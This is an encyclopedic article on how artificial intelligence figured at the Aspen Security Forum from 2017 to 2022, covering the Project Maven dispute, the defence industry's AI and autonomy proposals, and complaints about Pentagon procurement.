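# Artificial intelligence at the Aspen Security Forum, 2017 to 2022

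## What is the Aspen Security Forum, and when did AI reach its programme?

The Aspen Security Forum is a conference on national security and foreign policy. The Aspen Institute, a non-profit policy organisation based in Washington, holds it each summer in Aspen, Colorado. Over four days, serving and former officials, military commanders, foreign ministers and executives answer questions on stage, mostly from journalists. In a press release, the Aspen Institute (2019) called the July 2019 forum the tenth. The oldest entries in Aspen Security Forum (2024), the forum's online library of sessions with transcripts, date from 2010. Artificial intelligence had no session of its own in 2017. In 2018 it was one subject of a panel called "Emerging Technologies", and in 2023 two sessions had it in their titles.

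### Organisers, audience and sponsors

Clark Ervin, chairman of the Aspen Institute's Homeland Security Program, organised the forum in 2017. He opened that year's closing session, an interview with General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Tank Talk* (2017) is the institute's transcript of the session. By 2023 the forum had moved to the institute's Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign-policy body then co-chaired by Condoleezza Rice and the political scientist Joseph Nye. Anja Manuel was executive director of both the group and the forum.

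The date of the handover is uncertain. No moderator in 2017 or 2018 had a Strategy Group title. In 2019 the group's executive director, Nicholas Burns, moderated three of the sessions in the library, and in 2020 Burns and Manuel moderated three each. This suggests that the handover happened in 2019 or 2020, though they could have moderated sessions without the group running the conference.

Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Security Forum* describes a gathering of current and former officials from the homeland security and counter-terrorism agencies, industry leaders, private equity investors, bankers, venture capitalists, journalists and "concerned citizens". Students attend as forum scholars and ask questions from the audience.

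Companies pay for much of the forum. Ervin thanked five principal sponsors in 2017: the data-analysis firm Ayasdi, Deloitte, Lockheed Martin, the security-software company Symantec and the retailer Target. The consultancy Capgemini, the Association of the US Army and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, gave additional support. The 2019 sponsors were Accenture, American Airlines, Deloitte, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft, MITRE, Oracle, Symantec and the rocket company United Launch Alliance.

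Sponsors also took part in the sessions. Five of the nine 2019 sponsors (Accenture, Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec and United Launch Alliance) had an executive among that year's speakers. In 2017 a Capgemini vice-president introduced two former intelligence chiefs, according to the transcript in the Aspen Institute's *Under Assault* (2017), and a MITRE vice-president put the first audience question to Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence. Firms selling technology to the government were thus a regular part of the conversation, though none of this proves that a company bought a seat or a question.

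### How the interview shapes the talk

Some guests appear alone with an interviewer and others on a panel with a moderator, and the audience asks questions in the last part of the hour. The interviewer is usually a journalist, but in 2020 David McCormick, chief executive of the investment firm Bridgewater, questioned the defence secretary, Mark Esper. NBC News and MSNBC were the forum's media partners in 2017 and 2019, and according to the 2019 release, their journalists would "drive discussion throughout the week".

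Guests have some influence over how they are interviewed. Dunford told the hall, to laughter, that the organisers had asked him who should interview him and he had named Andrea Mitchell of NBC. Lester Holt of NBC talked with Coats for about an hour before their interview. In the transcript, the Aspen Institute's *At the Helm of the Intelligence Community* (2017), Holt brings up the renewal of Section 702, a surveillance law, as a conversation "I know you want to have".

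Otherwise the interviews follow the news. Mitchell began with Russia, and the audience laughed because everyone had expected it. Julia Ioffe of *The Atlantic* asked Coats about a *Washington Post* story that was about an hour and a half old. Coats answered several times that the details were classified. A subject like AI could enter such an interview only if the journalist or an audience member asked about it, or if the guest raised it unprompted. So when a general or an intelligence chief never mentions AI, it is partly because the interviewer didn't ask.

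### What people meant by AI

Artificial intelligence is a loose name for software that does things people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Between 2017 and 2022 most speakers who used the term meant machine learning. In machine learning, an engineer collects many examples, often with the right answers attached, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits them, whereas in ordinary programming the engineer writes out the rules. Computer vision is machine learning applied to images and video. To find vehicles in drone footage, for instance, people mark the vehicles in thousands of frames, the program fits itself to those frames, and it then searches unmarked footage.

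The terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" were used inconsistently at the time. AUSA's *Milley*, a report by the Association of the US Army on remarks by General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, refers to "machine learning and other artificial intelligence", which makes machine learning a branch of AI. It also mentions machines that might be capable of emotion. The Cipher Brief's *How Do You Code American Values into Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a different conference, does not distinguish the two terms in a sentence about sorting through large volumes of data. The speaker there was Robert Griffin, chief executive of Ayasdi. The forum tended to group AI with drones, quantum computing and similar fields under "emerging technologies".

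### The 2017 forum

The Aspen Security Forum (2017) programme ran from 19 to 22 July and had 21 sessions. They covered the war against ISIS, Russian interference in elections, NATO, the Iran nuclear deal, Afghanistan, North Korea, China, surveillance and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. None had AI or any other technology in its title. On the last evening, Ervin listed the issues the forum had covered: terrorism, cyber security, Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

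The panel closest to an AI session was "War By Other Means", and only because Griffin was on it. The other speakers were Jeff Greene of Symantec, Joshua Skule of the FBI and Clint Watts of George Washington University. Ayasdi and Symantec were both sponsors. Griffin spoke about AI elsewhere, but that is not evidence that the panel discussed it, and the Aspen Security Forum page for the session lists only names and positions.

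AI was more likely to come up in four interviews that year, because the guests ran large military or intelligence organisations. Transcripts of two of them show whether it did.

Dunford did not mention AI. The subject would have fitted best near the end, when a questioner from Deloitte asked how years of budget disputes had affected the armed forces. Dunford answered that the American advantage over its rivals had eroded because the Pentagon had paid for current operations at the expense of future capability, innovation, and science and technology. He said that if the trend continued, whoever held his post in 2021, 2022 or 2023 would no longer be able to claim an advantage. He then said the rivals were working on anti-ship cruise and ballistic missiles, cyber and electronic capabilities, and ways to deny access to space.

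Coats did not mention AI either, though Holt asked directly whether the agencies were keeping up with technology. He compared the contest to a game of chess, then complained about procurement. He said the head of Google or Facebook could order a new tool into use within three months, whereas an intelligence agency needed both houses of Congress to authorise it and the appropriations committees to fund it. He came closest to discussing AI when a computer science student asked about slow security clearances, and he replied that some automation could help detect breaches once staff were under continuous evaluation.

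The evidence is weaker for General Tony Thomas, head of US Special Operations Command. *SOCOM Commander Reiterates Relevancy of Special Ops Capability Worldwide* (Garamone, 2017), the Defense Department's report on his interview, covers ISIS, Afghanistan, Russia's neighbours and North Korea. It quotes Thomas's worry about "the need to transform" but does not mention AI. A news story leaves out most of a long interview, so Thomas may still have mentioned it. The forum's library lists a transcript, which could settle the question.

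Admiral Mike Rogers, who led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, spoke on the last morning. The library lists no transcript for that session, but Lawfare's *Video from the 2017 Aspen Security Forum* (2017) includes a video that was public at the time. Dunford mentioned that afternoon that Rogers had talked about cyber, but it is unclear whether Rogers also talked about AI.

### From 2018 to 2022

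The Aspen Security Forum (2018) programme had 20 sessions, including one called "Emerging Technologies". HSToday, a homeland security news site, published a description of the panel that lists artificial intelligence first, ahead of drones, robots, quantum computing and data analytics. The speakers were Teresa Carlson of Amazon Web Services, Stacey Dixon of the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, Representative Will Hurd and Samuel Visner of MITRE.

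For the years 2019 to 2022, the Aspen Security Forum library lists each session's speakers and moderators but almost never its title.

| Edition | Sessions in the transcript library | Titles available | Sessions named for AI or emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 (of 21 held) | all | none |
| 2018 | 20 (of 20 held) | all | "Emerging Technologies" |
| 2019 | 27 | one | unknown |
| 2020 | 32 | one | unknown |
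| 2021, online | 5 | none | unknown |
| 2021, in person | 7 | none | unknown |
| 2022, Aspen | 14 | none | unknown |
| 2023 | 34 | all | two named for AI |

AI was certainly discussed in 2019. Van Dam (2019), in *Tenth annual Aspen Security Forum*, an article for the Defense Intelligence Agency, listed it on that year's agenda with cyber threats, violent extremism and space, but did not link it to a session. The institute's release before the event mentioned only "developments in cyberspace and technology". The only 2019 title that survives in the library concerns misinformation and cyber campaigns. Mike Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was on a panel with executives from Oracle and McKinsey. Thomas, by then retired, appeared with Chris Brose of the weapons company Anduril.

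The only surviving title from 2020 is for a session with the head of the World Health Organization. Brose came back for a solo interview, and Brown joined a panel with Ryan Tseng, chief executive of Shield AI. That company's name is the only place "AI" appears in the library's listings for 2019 to 2022. The online edition of 2021 included Anne Neuberger, the White House official for cyber and emerging technologies. The in-person edition that year had seven listed sessions, and its guests included Milley, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

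The library is plainly incomplete for July 2022. It omits the AI panel at which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke. It also omits a panel with two members of Congress and General Richard Clarke, Thomas's successor at Special Operations Command, although DVIDS's *Socom Commander Speaks at Security Forum* (2022), an entry in the US military's media archive, has a 44-minute video of it. These gaps make it impossible to confirm that the 2022 AI panel was the first session with AI in its title. No session in 2017 or 2018 had AI in its title, but any of the sessions from 2019 to 2021 whose titles are missing might have.

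### Titles, speaker lists and transcripts

Session titles show what the organisers thought deserved an hour and how they chose to present it, but they are a poor guide to what people said. "At the Helm of the Intelligence Community" included a substantial exchange about technology, which its title doesn't suggest, and the title "Emerging Technologies" doesn't mention AI, the first subject in the session's description. Counting titles therefore understates how often AI came up, and only transcripts and recordings could show by how much.

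The forum's speaker list for 2017 and Lawfare's, published within days of the event, include the same 21 sessions but differ on who took part in five of them. For the panel about Russian interference, for example, the forum lists Ned Price, a former White House official, while Lawfare lists Peter Clement, a CIA officer.

Transcripts are the best evidence, but coverage is incomplete. In a release, the Aspen Institute (2017) directed the public to the forum's website for video, audio and transcripts, but the library now lists transcripts for fewer than half of that year's sessions. It lists transcripts for all 20 sessions in 2018. The library has no full programme for 2019 to 2022, so the proportion for those years can't be worked out from the library alone. The transcripts also contain errors and guesses. The typist of the Dunford interview marked several names as phonetic guesses and in one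 passage typed the Army's new "security force assistance brigades" as "security forces systems brigades".

### The 2023 programme

Session titles were back by the summer of 2023, the first after ChatGPT's release. The library lists 34 sessions for that year. Half were "fireside chats", whose titles give little more than the guest's name. Of the 17 named for a subject, two were about AI: "The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence" and "Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence". None of the 41 sessions in 2017 and 2018 had been about AI.

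The speakers were also more senior in 2023 than in 2018. The 2018 panel included the vice-president of Amazon's public-sector cloud business and the deputy director of IARPA. Speakers at the two AI sessions in 2023 included Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office; Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; and Rob Joyce, the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity. Manuel, who by then ran the forum, spoke on the first panel.

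Manuel also spoke in a third session, "New Technologies and Old Treaties: Are International Limits on Weapons Still Possible?", with Esper and Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control. Jenkins had also been on a 2018 Aspen panel about a new nuclear arms race.

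## How did the Project Maven dispute bear on the forum?

The forum held its "Emerging Technologies" panel on 20 July 2018, seven weeks after Google announced that it would end its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to drone video. Thousands of Google employees had demanded that the company withdraw. The panel's moderator asked an Amazon executive whether Amazon had set any limits on its own military work. At the 2019 forum, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit discussed the protests at Google and Microsoft. The main press reports do not quote anyone on either panel mentioning Maven by name, so it was background to both discussions.

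### How Maven worked

The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 to reduce the work of intelligence analysts, who had to search drone video. The software labelled the types of object in the footage, such as people and buildings, and analysts used the labels to gather information and focus on possible targets. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom that interviewed people familiar with the partly classified programme, reported that the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes.

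Maven cost about $70 million in 2017, out of a Pentagon budget of around $600 billion, and was far from complete when Google pulled out. It was more important than its budget suggests. According to *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, it was the American military's first deep-learning system in operational use. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that passes an image through many layers of calculation, which turn the raw data into increasingly abstract descriptions.

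Google supplied AI software for Project Maven. The Center for Public Integrity does not describe the software in more detail. Google had tried to keep its involvement quiet, but the news sites Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March 2018.

### Why Google's employees objected

According to CNAS, roughly 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees signed a petition to stop the company from building "warfare technology". Several others resigned.

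The employees objected mainly to how the labels would be used. A former employee told the Center for Public Integrity that colleagues heard about drones and machine learning and soon concluded that Google was enabling targeted killing. Many also felt deceived. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had said nobody would use its Pentagon work for lethal purposes, although senior Air Force officers had openly stated that aim. The former employee described a split within technology companies between executives, who answered to shareholders and wanted defence contracts, and staff, who had to build the products and felt "morally complicit".

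Maven did not choose targets by itself, but the objection to it doesn't depend on that, because software can contribute to a killing without making the decision to attack. Finding things in video is the first part of what the military calls the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target, through the decision to attack, to the attack itself. Critics outside Google feared that better analysis of surveillance footage would encourage strikes on people whose movements merely looked suspicious.

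Pentagon policy also did not guarantee that the software would stay at that early stage. A 2012 policy allowed AI in any weapon as long as commanders kept "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it did not define that phrase, which still confused officials in 2018. Three senior officials had to review any weapon that a computer could set off on its own, though none had yet come before them. In August 2018 a Pentagon strategy document said that the technology behind unmanned vehicles would make it possible to build systems that "could independently select and attack targets".

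Google announced on 1 June 2018 that it would let its Maven contract expire in 2019. Less than a week later it published a set of AI principles, which ruled out weapons and any other technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. The wording left Maven's own status open, because whether labelling a building "directly" facilitates an injury depends on how many steps separate the label from the missile. Google did not rule out other defence contracts.

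### The case against the withdrawal

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence and later vice chair of the AI commission, gave the best-known reply on 26 June 2018, at a Washington conference run by the news site Defense One rather than at Aspen. C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, reported that current and former officials at the conference criticised Google for "creating a moral hazard". Writers often credit the phrase to Work, the only one of them C4ISRNET quotes criticising Google directly, but the site attributes it to the officials as a group.

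In economics, moral hazard means that people take greater risks because somebody else will bear the consequences. Google's critics used the term more loosely. The CNAS essay, published four days before Work spoke, also called the withdrawal a moral hazard. It argued that the military would adopt AI whatever Google did, that the change would bring ethical and technical risks, and that the military would need talented researchers to help it stay within ethical limits. On this view, a company that withdraws avoids blame but leaves soldiers and civilians with worse software. Chris Lynch, head of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, made the same argument to the Center for Public Integrity. He said the Pentagon would go ahead with less capable people if it had to, and that their mistakes could endanger young servicemen and women.

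Work granted that the data might eventually contribute to harming someone, but said it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians from an attack. He called the employees' reasoning "a bank shot", a billiards term for an indirect shot, because people would review the data before anyone used it in a strike. He then accused the employees of inconsistency. Google was planning an AI centre in China, and Work said that whatever went into it would reach the Chinese government and eventually the Chinese military, yet he had seen no Google employee object.

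These arguments vary in strength. The figure of 500 was an illustration, not an estimate, and someone could guess at a number of wrongful deaths in the same way. Human review is a better answer, but only if the reviewer has the time and information to overrule the software. The point about China may show that the employees were selective, but they could still be right about Maven. Lynch's argument is the hardest for them to answer, because their departure did not stop the programme. More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's share of the work. Even so, his argument shows only that somebody competent should do the job, not that a particular Google engineer, who had joined a search company, was obliged to.

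The loss caused some alarm inside the Pentagon. A memo of 28 June, sent to about 50 defence officials, said the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, and made disaster relief its first major task. It also asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel of technology executives and experts, to draft ethical principles for military AI. Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, said he was seeking out critics and called their concerns "valid and legitimate". Other officials were less conciliatory, and some called Google unpatriotic. General Dunford, who had said nothing about AI in his 2017 Aspen interview, complained at another conference in November 2018 about companies that shared intellectual property with China and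 then refused to work for the American military.

### The panel of July 2018

Aspen Public Radio billed the panel's speakers as coming from a "brave new world" to explain the "promise and peril" of AI and the other technologies under discussion. The Aspen Security Forum page for the session lists only their names and posts. Sorini (2018), in *Highlights from the 2018 Aspen Security Forum*, does not mention the panel but says that the Aspen Institute put videos of every session on YouTube. The Intercept published the fullest press account, which is almost entirely about Teresa Carlson, who ran Amazon Web Services' public-sector business.

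Carlson also faced a protest. Amazon employees had written to Jeff Bezos, the chief executive, objecting to the company's sale of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to law enforcement. Their letter cited the Department of Homeland Security's treatment of refugees and immigrants. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had warned that police could use the software to monitor minorities and dissidents constantly.

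The moderator, Cecilia Kang of *The New York Times*, asked about the gap between those employees and Amazon's executives. Carlson said that employees "need a voice", but that Amazon was committed to the American government and the other governments it worked with. She added that she couldn't speak for any other company. She may have meant Google, though employees at Microsoft and Salesforce were also protesting at the time, over their companies' work for Homeland Security.

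Kang then asked whether Amazon had drawn any red lines about defence work. "We have not drawn any lines there," Carlson said. She argued that the government should have the most advanced tools available so that its adversaries did not get ahead. She acknowledged that there would always be "bad actors" and said that Amazon often did not know everything its customers were using a tool for. If a customer used the technology illegally, Amazon could take it back under what she called "ethical-use rights".

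About six weeks after Google set limits based on a technology's purpose, Amazon's representative set one based only on whether the customer was breaking the law. The Intercept pointed out that it was unclear what such rights could do about lawful activities, such as the immigration enforcement that Amazon's employees objected to. A company that doesn't know how its customers use a tool will also seldom find out that one of them has misused it.

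An example came the following week, when the ACLU tested Rekognition and found that it wrongly identified 28 members of Congress. Amazon blamed the ACLU's choice of confidence threshold, the minimum confidence score at which the program reports a match. But a police force could make the same choice, and by Carlson's own account Amazon might never hear of it. Biometric Update's *Amazon to continue selling facial recognition technology to law enforcement*, which relays a report by the trade site FedScoop, says that the company would keep marketing the software to government and police customers.

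The Intercept quotes none of the other three speakers: Stacey Dixon of IARPA, Representative Will Hurd and Samuel Visner, who directed a cybersecurity research centre at MITRE. A few weeks earlier, at the Defense One conference in June, Dixon had said that AI could not be required to be perfect, because on those terms "we are never going to be able to trust automation". Only the recording can show whether she repeated this at Aspen or what Hurd and Visner said.

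Amazon ran a large cloud computing system for the intelligence agencies and was bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Emails leaked to The Intercept showed that it had also handled "some work loads" for Maven. The Intercept reports this as background, not as something Carlson said on stage. MITRE also depended on government work. Nobody from Google was on the panel, and none of the four speakers represented the protesting employees. The audience heard the employees' case through Kang's questions.

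### Kara Swisher's panel in 2019

The subject came up again a year later, this time with a military buyer on stage. On 19 July 2019 the technology journalist Kara Swisher moderated a panel with Mike Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit; Edward Screven, Oracle's chief corporate architect; and Tucker Bailey, who led the cybersecurity practice at the consultancy McKinsey. The forum's listing, by Oakes (2019), gives the names but no title for the panel. DVIDS's *Innovation Unit Director Discusses Technology, National Security at Aspen Security Forum* (2019) has a 47-minute video, captioned as being about "a new era of innovation in technology and national security". The caption may echo the panel's title, which remains unconfirmed.

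According to Defense One's *DIU chief says U.S. not doing enough against China threat* (2019), Brown discussed the Google and Microsoft employees who had denounced their companies' work for the Pentagon. He said matters became more complex with multinational companies, and that the Pentagon needed to be "an easier customer" for them by moving faster and getting money to the right places. Defense One also reports that Brown's unit had been involved with Maven, but does not quote him on the programme.

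Brown's answer, faster contracts, would help a company that wanted Pentagon business and found the paperwork intolerable, but it did not address the employees' objection that the work was wrong. Marcuse had come closer to addressing that objection in 2018, when he told the Center for Public Integrity that the Pentagon had to offer outside experts a "meaningful, verifiable commitment" and accept some constraints on what it would do.

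Brown saw China as the larger issue and called it "the most strategic threat of our generation". He said that national security followed from economic prosperity, that technology was the new battleground, and that the United States needed to invest heavily in scientific education and federal research. If he was right, a refusal by Google harms the country beyond the loss of one contract, because most of the companies with the strongest AI researchers were outside the defence industry.

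Defense One quotes neither Screven nor Bailey. Whatever Screven said about how the Pentagon bought technology, Oracle, a sponsor of the forum that year, had a direct interest in it. The company had gone to court over the Pentagon cloud contract that Amazon wanted, and the court had ruled against it on 12 July, a week before the panel. In a June transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2019), a reporter asked Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, how far the choice of a winner depended on the coming ruling, and Deasy replied that the two were "disconnected events".

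The institute's recap of the week, Purves's *Staying Secure by Staying Together*, also leaves out this panel and concentrates on alliances, elections and China. Purves calls the 2019 forum the first that the Aspen Strategy Group presented, so the change of organiser dates to that year.

### Maven and Google's principles since then

Google revised its AI principles in February 2025 and removed the pledge about weapons.

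Project Maven continued after the dispute. CNAS's *Project Maven* (2026), a notice for an event held on 25 March 2026, says that AI systems "born from Project Maven" helped to identify and prioritise thousands of targets in American strikes on Iran. In 2018 the software labelled objects and analysts looked for targets among them. Helping to rank targets is a later step in the kill chain and closer to what Google's employees had feared, though the notice does not say how closely people checked the results before a strike. It also says that relations between the Pentagon and the companies building these tools had "fractured in public view".

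## What did defence and intelligence speakers want from AI, and what stood in the way?

In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence, told the forum that AI would help replace the main military intelligence database. The defence speakers whose remarks are on record, mostly from 2020 and 2021, wanted to buy AI from commercial companies, along with autonomous machines, which do part of their job without a person steering them. They complained that the Pentagon took years to pay for anything new, and they thought the delay was dangerous because of China.

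### MARS, the new intelligence database

On the second day of the July 2019 forum, Jim Sciutto of CNN asked the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, about the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS. Ashley said that MARS would replace the existing database, and that AI and computer vision would make possible "a much richer information environment". The quotation comes from Van Dam's article for the DIA, which includes only one sentence of Ashley's about the system.

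The existing database was the armed forces' shared reference file on foreign militaries, with entries for their units, equipment and installations. Entries go out of date whenever a unit moves or an airfield gets a longer runway. Computer vision could search new satellite images for such changes, which analysts would otherwise have to find by eye, and propose corrections. Maven did similar work with drone video. Van Dam does not quote Ashley on how MARS would make these updates or how anyone would catch the software's mistakes.

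### Chris Brose's case for many cheap machines

Chris Brose, chief strategy officer of Anduril, had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee and an adviser to Senator John McCain. At the 2019 forum, he and Tony Thomas, the retired head of Special Operations Command, took part in "The Battle with China for Military Technological Dominance", which David Sanger of *The New York Times* moderated. The forum's page for the session lists their names but has no transcript.

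Class Central, a website that catalogues online courses, lists chapter headings for a 49-minute video of the session, including "AI in the Pentagon", "A failure of imagination", "Carrier bashing" and "Unmanned systems". AI came up, but the headings don't show what either man said about it. The heading after "Unmanned systems", "Iranian airliner", may refer to the passenger flight that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The ship's crew, who were using a highly automated weapon system, mistook the plane for a fighter. Only the recording can confirm whether the panel discussed this incident.

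The record of Brose's second appearance has just as little detail. On 4 August 2020, David Ignatius of *The Washington Post* interviewed Brose about a new book, *The Kill Chain*. Aspen Security Forum's *The Kill Chain* (2020) lists only the two speakers, and Class Central's *The Kill Chain* again gives chapter headings, including "The value of machine learning". None of the headings mentions human control of force. Anything Brose said about it at Aspen is on the 51-minute recording.

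Brose had explained the book's argument ten weeks earlier at a webinar in Washington, transcribed in Brookings Institution's *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020). Brose said China had built its forces specifically to defeat the American way of fighting. Its missiles could reach bases that the United States had assumed were safe, and it had weapons against satellites and computer networks. The American military depended on small numbers of large, expensive machines that took many people to run and were hard to replace. Brose expected these machines to have great difficulty surviving.

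Brose proposed "almost kind of inversion of our current military", with large networks of smaller, cheaper machines that commanders could afford to lose. AI would reduce the number of people needed to run them, because one person can operate many drones if they fly and search by themselves, while drones without that ability each need a pilot. Brose no longer thought the United States could dominate the western Pacific. He thought it should aim to stop China from dominating it, an easier task that suits large numbers of cheap weapons.

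Brose thought moving about 5 per cent of the Pentagon's budget each year would make a large difference. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official on the same webinar, called that figure "almost mind boggling". She said moving perhaps 2 per cent had felt like a huge win near the end of the Obama administration.

The proposal makes human control harder. A person who runs fifty machines cannot watch each one closely, so the software has to make more of the decisions. The Pentagon's 2012 policy was vague on the separate question of whether the software may also decide to fire.

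At the webinar, Brose discussed escalation as a reason to build these forces. If the United States could no longer deter China with conventional weapons, it would have to rely more on nuclear threats, and Brose did not want every dispute to go to the brink of nuclear war. This is a good argument about leaders' choices, but it doesn't cover a clash that starts by accident, for instance because automated systems on two sides misread each other. Having more of those systems could make such a clash more likely.

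### The valley of death

The 2020 forum took place online and ended on 6 August with a panel on buying new technology. The Aspen Security Forum's *On the Front Lines of Defense Innovation in the Digital World* (2020) is a transcript of the full hour-long panel. It does not label the speakers, but the moderator, Anja Manuel, usually called on people by name, so it is clear who gave most of the answers. The U.S. Department of Defense's news report on the panel, *DOD Innovation Speed Must Increase to Modernize*, confirms several remarks by Mike Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit.

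The other guests were Ryan Tseng, chief executive of Shield AI; Kathleen Hicks of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank; and Eric Chewning of McKinsey, who had recently been chief of staff to the defence secretary, Mark Esper. Tseng said Shield AI put AI "on the edge", meaning on equipment in the field rather than in a distant data centre.

Hicks described the "valley of death", the gap between a company's first small research contract from the Pentagon and a much larger contract, when one of the armed services buys the product in quantity. Investors put up money in the hope of the larger contract, but the company may wait years for it. The service has to want the product and have room for it in the budget, and Congress has to approve the new programme. Hicks said the problem was decades old and that traditional contractors suffered from it too,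 but had learned to absorb the risk.

Brown put the wait at two years, one inside the Pentagon and one with Congress, because Congress asks the Pentagon to budget that far ahead. If a drone passed its military trials in August 2020 and nobody had planned for it, the service might have no money to buy it until August 2022. Chewning said that the average Pentagon development cycle was even longer, at five to ten years, and that a small company would also need an accounting system that met the Pentagon's rules. Someone interjected that the company would be out of business by then. Another speaker, probably Tseng, said that a company with a two- or three-year lead could lose it while waiting, because rivals could see what it had done and copy it.

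Ash Carter, then defence secretary, had set up the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015. The unit pays a company for a prototype, and the military tests it. Tseng said that Shield AI could not have sold to the Pentagon without the unit. Manuel credited it with more than 160 contracts and 60 first-time suppliers, and called it a huge success. Brown was less impressed: "I feel like we're just scratching the surface." Brown said that the 60 suppliers needed to be 600, and that the unit influenced only about $500 million of purchases, whereas the Pentagon bought $200 billion to $400 billion of goods and services a year. That is between one dollar in 400 and one in 800, or less if the $500 million covered all five years rather than one, which Brown didn't specify.

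By this account, trials were no longer the main obstacle. Brown quoted General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying, "Enough prototyping already. We know this works." Brown thought that the Pentagon now had suitable kinds of contract but lacked money it could move quickly, and that Congress would have to trust it with more discretion to fix this.

Manuel asked "Mike or others" whether the Pentagon should set aside part of its purchasing budget for experiments, as a venture capital fund does. The speaker who replied, almost certainly Brown, said the Pentagon just needed to be able to redirect some of the budget from what it had planned two years earlier, and that 10 per cent "would be a huge amount". Based on Brown's estimate of Pentagon purchases, 10 per cent would be $20 billion to $40 billion a year. The speaker added that this would be less risky than it sounded, because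 competition in the commercial market had already shown which products worked.

This argument is more convincing for office software than for AI in a weapon. A program that recognises vehicles well enough for a commercial customer may fail in smoke, or when an enemy has disguised the vehicles. Commercial use doesn't test for either, so the military would still have to.

The complaint came up again at the July 2023 forum, where Gordon Lubold of *The Wall Street Journal* moderated a session with Brown's successor, Douglas Beck. Lubold called the faster delivery of new technology "a perennial question" and, according to the Aspen Security Forum transcript, admitted he had been tempted to ask why they were still talking about it.

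### Obstacles besides the budget

Chewning argued that the services needed a "warfighting concept", an agreed idea of how they would fight with the new equipment, as well as faster contracts. Until they had one, he said, they would not buy the equipment in large numbers. Esper had told them to produce a joint concept by December 2020. Hicks agreed that concepts mattered but thought they often came from trying things out, so the services needed money, people and time for large experiments.

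Tseng had difficulty with requirements, the formal statements of what a service needs. Officials often told Shield AI that its product was great but that they couldn't buy it because they had no requirement for it. Tseng said that nobody had asked for the Model T or the iPhone either.

Career incentives also discouraged change. Hicks said that the manager of a large weapons programme typically wanted to get in and out of the job "with nothing happening on your watch". Tseng said that people at a technology company were expected to take risks and had to justify holding back, while people in government had to fill in a form to justify doing something differently.

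Finally, new equipment had to compete with old. Hicks said that the established contractors had long planned how to win support in Congress, and that much of the older equipment was useful, which made it hard to cut. When Manuel asked which systems should be scrapped, nobody named one, though Hicks suggested that the military might need fewer of its older aircraft and aircraft carriers than it had planned.

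The panel hardly discussed AI itself, and its complaints would have applied equally to other technologies, such as batteries or satellites. Brown included AI in a list of technologies that mattered in the competition with China, Tseng mentioned it when describing the company, and Hicks cited the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as an example of the services sharing what they knew.

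### The argument from competition with China

Esper had spoken to the forum from the Pentagon the day before, 5 August. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Esper details ‘vigorous’ Defense Department reorientation to confront China’s rise* (2020) quotes him saying it was time "we competed much more vigorously with China". Half of the National Defense University's curriculum was to be about China. He did not think a war was inevitable, and planned to visit China before the end of the year to reduce the chance of miscalculation.

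It is unclear how much Esper said about AI. 315th Airlift Wing's *Esper Discusses COVID-19, Inclusion, National Defense Strategy*, a reposted Pentagon news story, includes "game-changing technologies" among Esper's goals but doesn't mention AI. Shield AI's *The Pentagon is Failing to Scale Emerging Technology, Senior Leaders Say* (2020) summarises a FedScoop article on the forum. It says Esper, Brown, Tseng and others discussed the importance of AI and how to bring new technology into the Pentagon, but it doesn't separate Esper's remarks from the other speakers'.

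Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence, spoke just before Brown's panel. According to i360Gov's *Flournoy*, an excerpt from a *Defense News* report, she called America's ability to deter China and Russia "an eroding asset" and wanted the next defence secretary to invest heavily in new technology, even at the expense of existing forces.

Brown returned to the subject at the forum's Washington edition in 2021, in a session called "Preserving America's Technological Edge". The sources disagree about the date. *Tech Advantage Critical to Prevail in Strategic Competition With China* (Cronk, 2021), a Pentagon news story dated 8 November, reports that Brown spoke "yesterday". But Washington Technology's *DIU director* (2021) gives the date as 4 November, and DVIDS's video *Top Defense Innovation Leader Talks About Preserving Tech Edge* (2021) was posted that afternoon, so the session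 cannot have been later.

The other speakers were Teresa Shea of the weapons manufacturer Raytheon and Chris Lynch, who had defended military AI as a Pentagon official in 2018 and now ran the defence software company Rebellion Defense. Nancy Youssef of *The Wall Street Journal* moderated. Brown said that the United States was losing its technological edge "at a rapid rate". This time Brown's main criticism was that requirements were based on the assumption that the Pentagon was omniscient and knew exactly what companies should build. Brown wanted fewer people involved in each decision and a return to a "risk-taking spirit".

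Lynch said that defence was entering a "software era" and that people should get as excited about software as about tanks and jets. Washington Technology does not quote Lynch or Brown on AI, and neither it nor Cronk quotes Shea at all.

### Was moving slowly the main danger?

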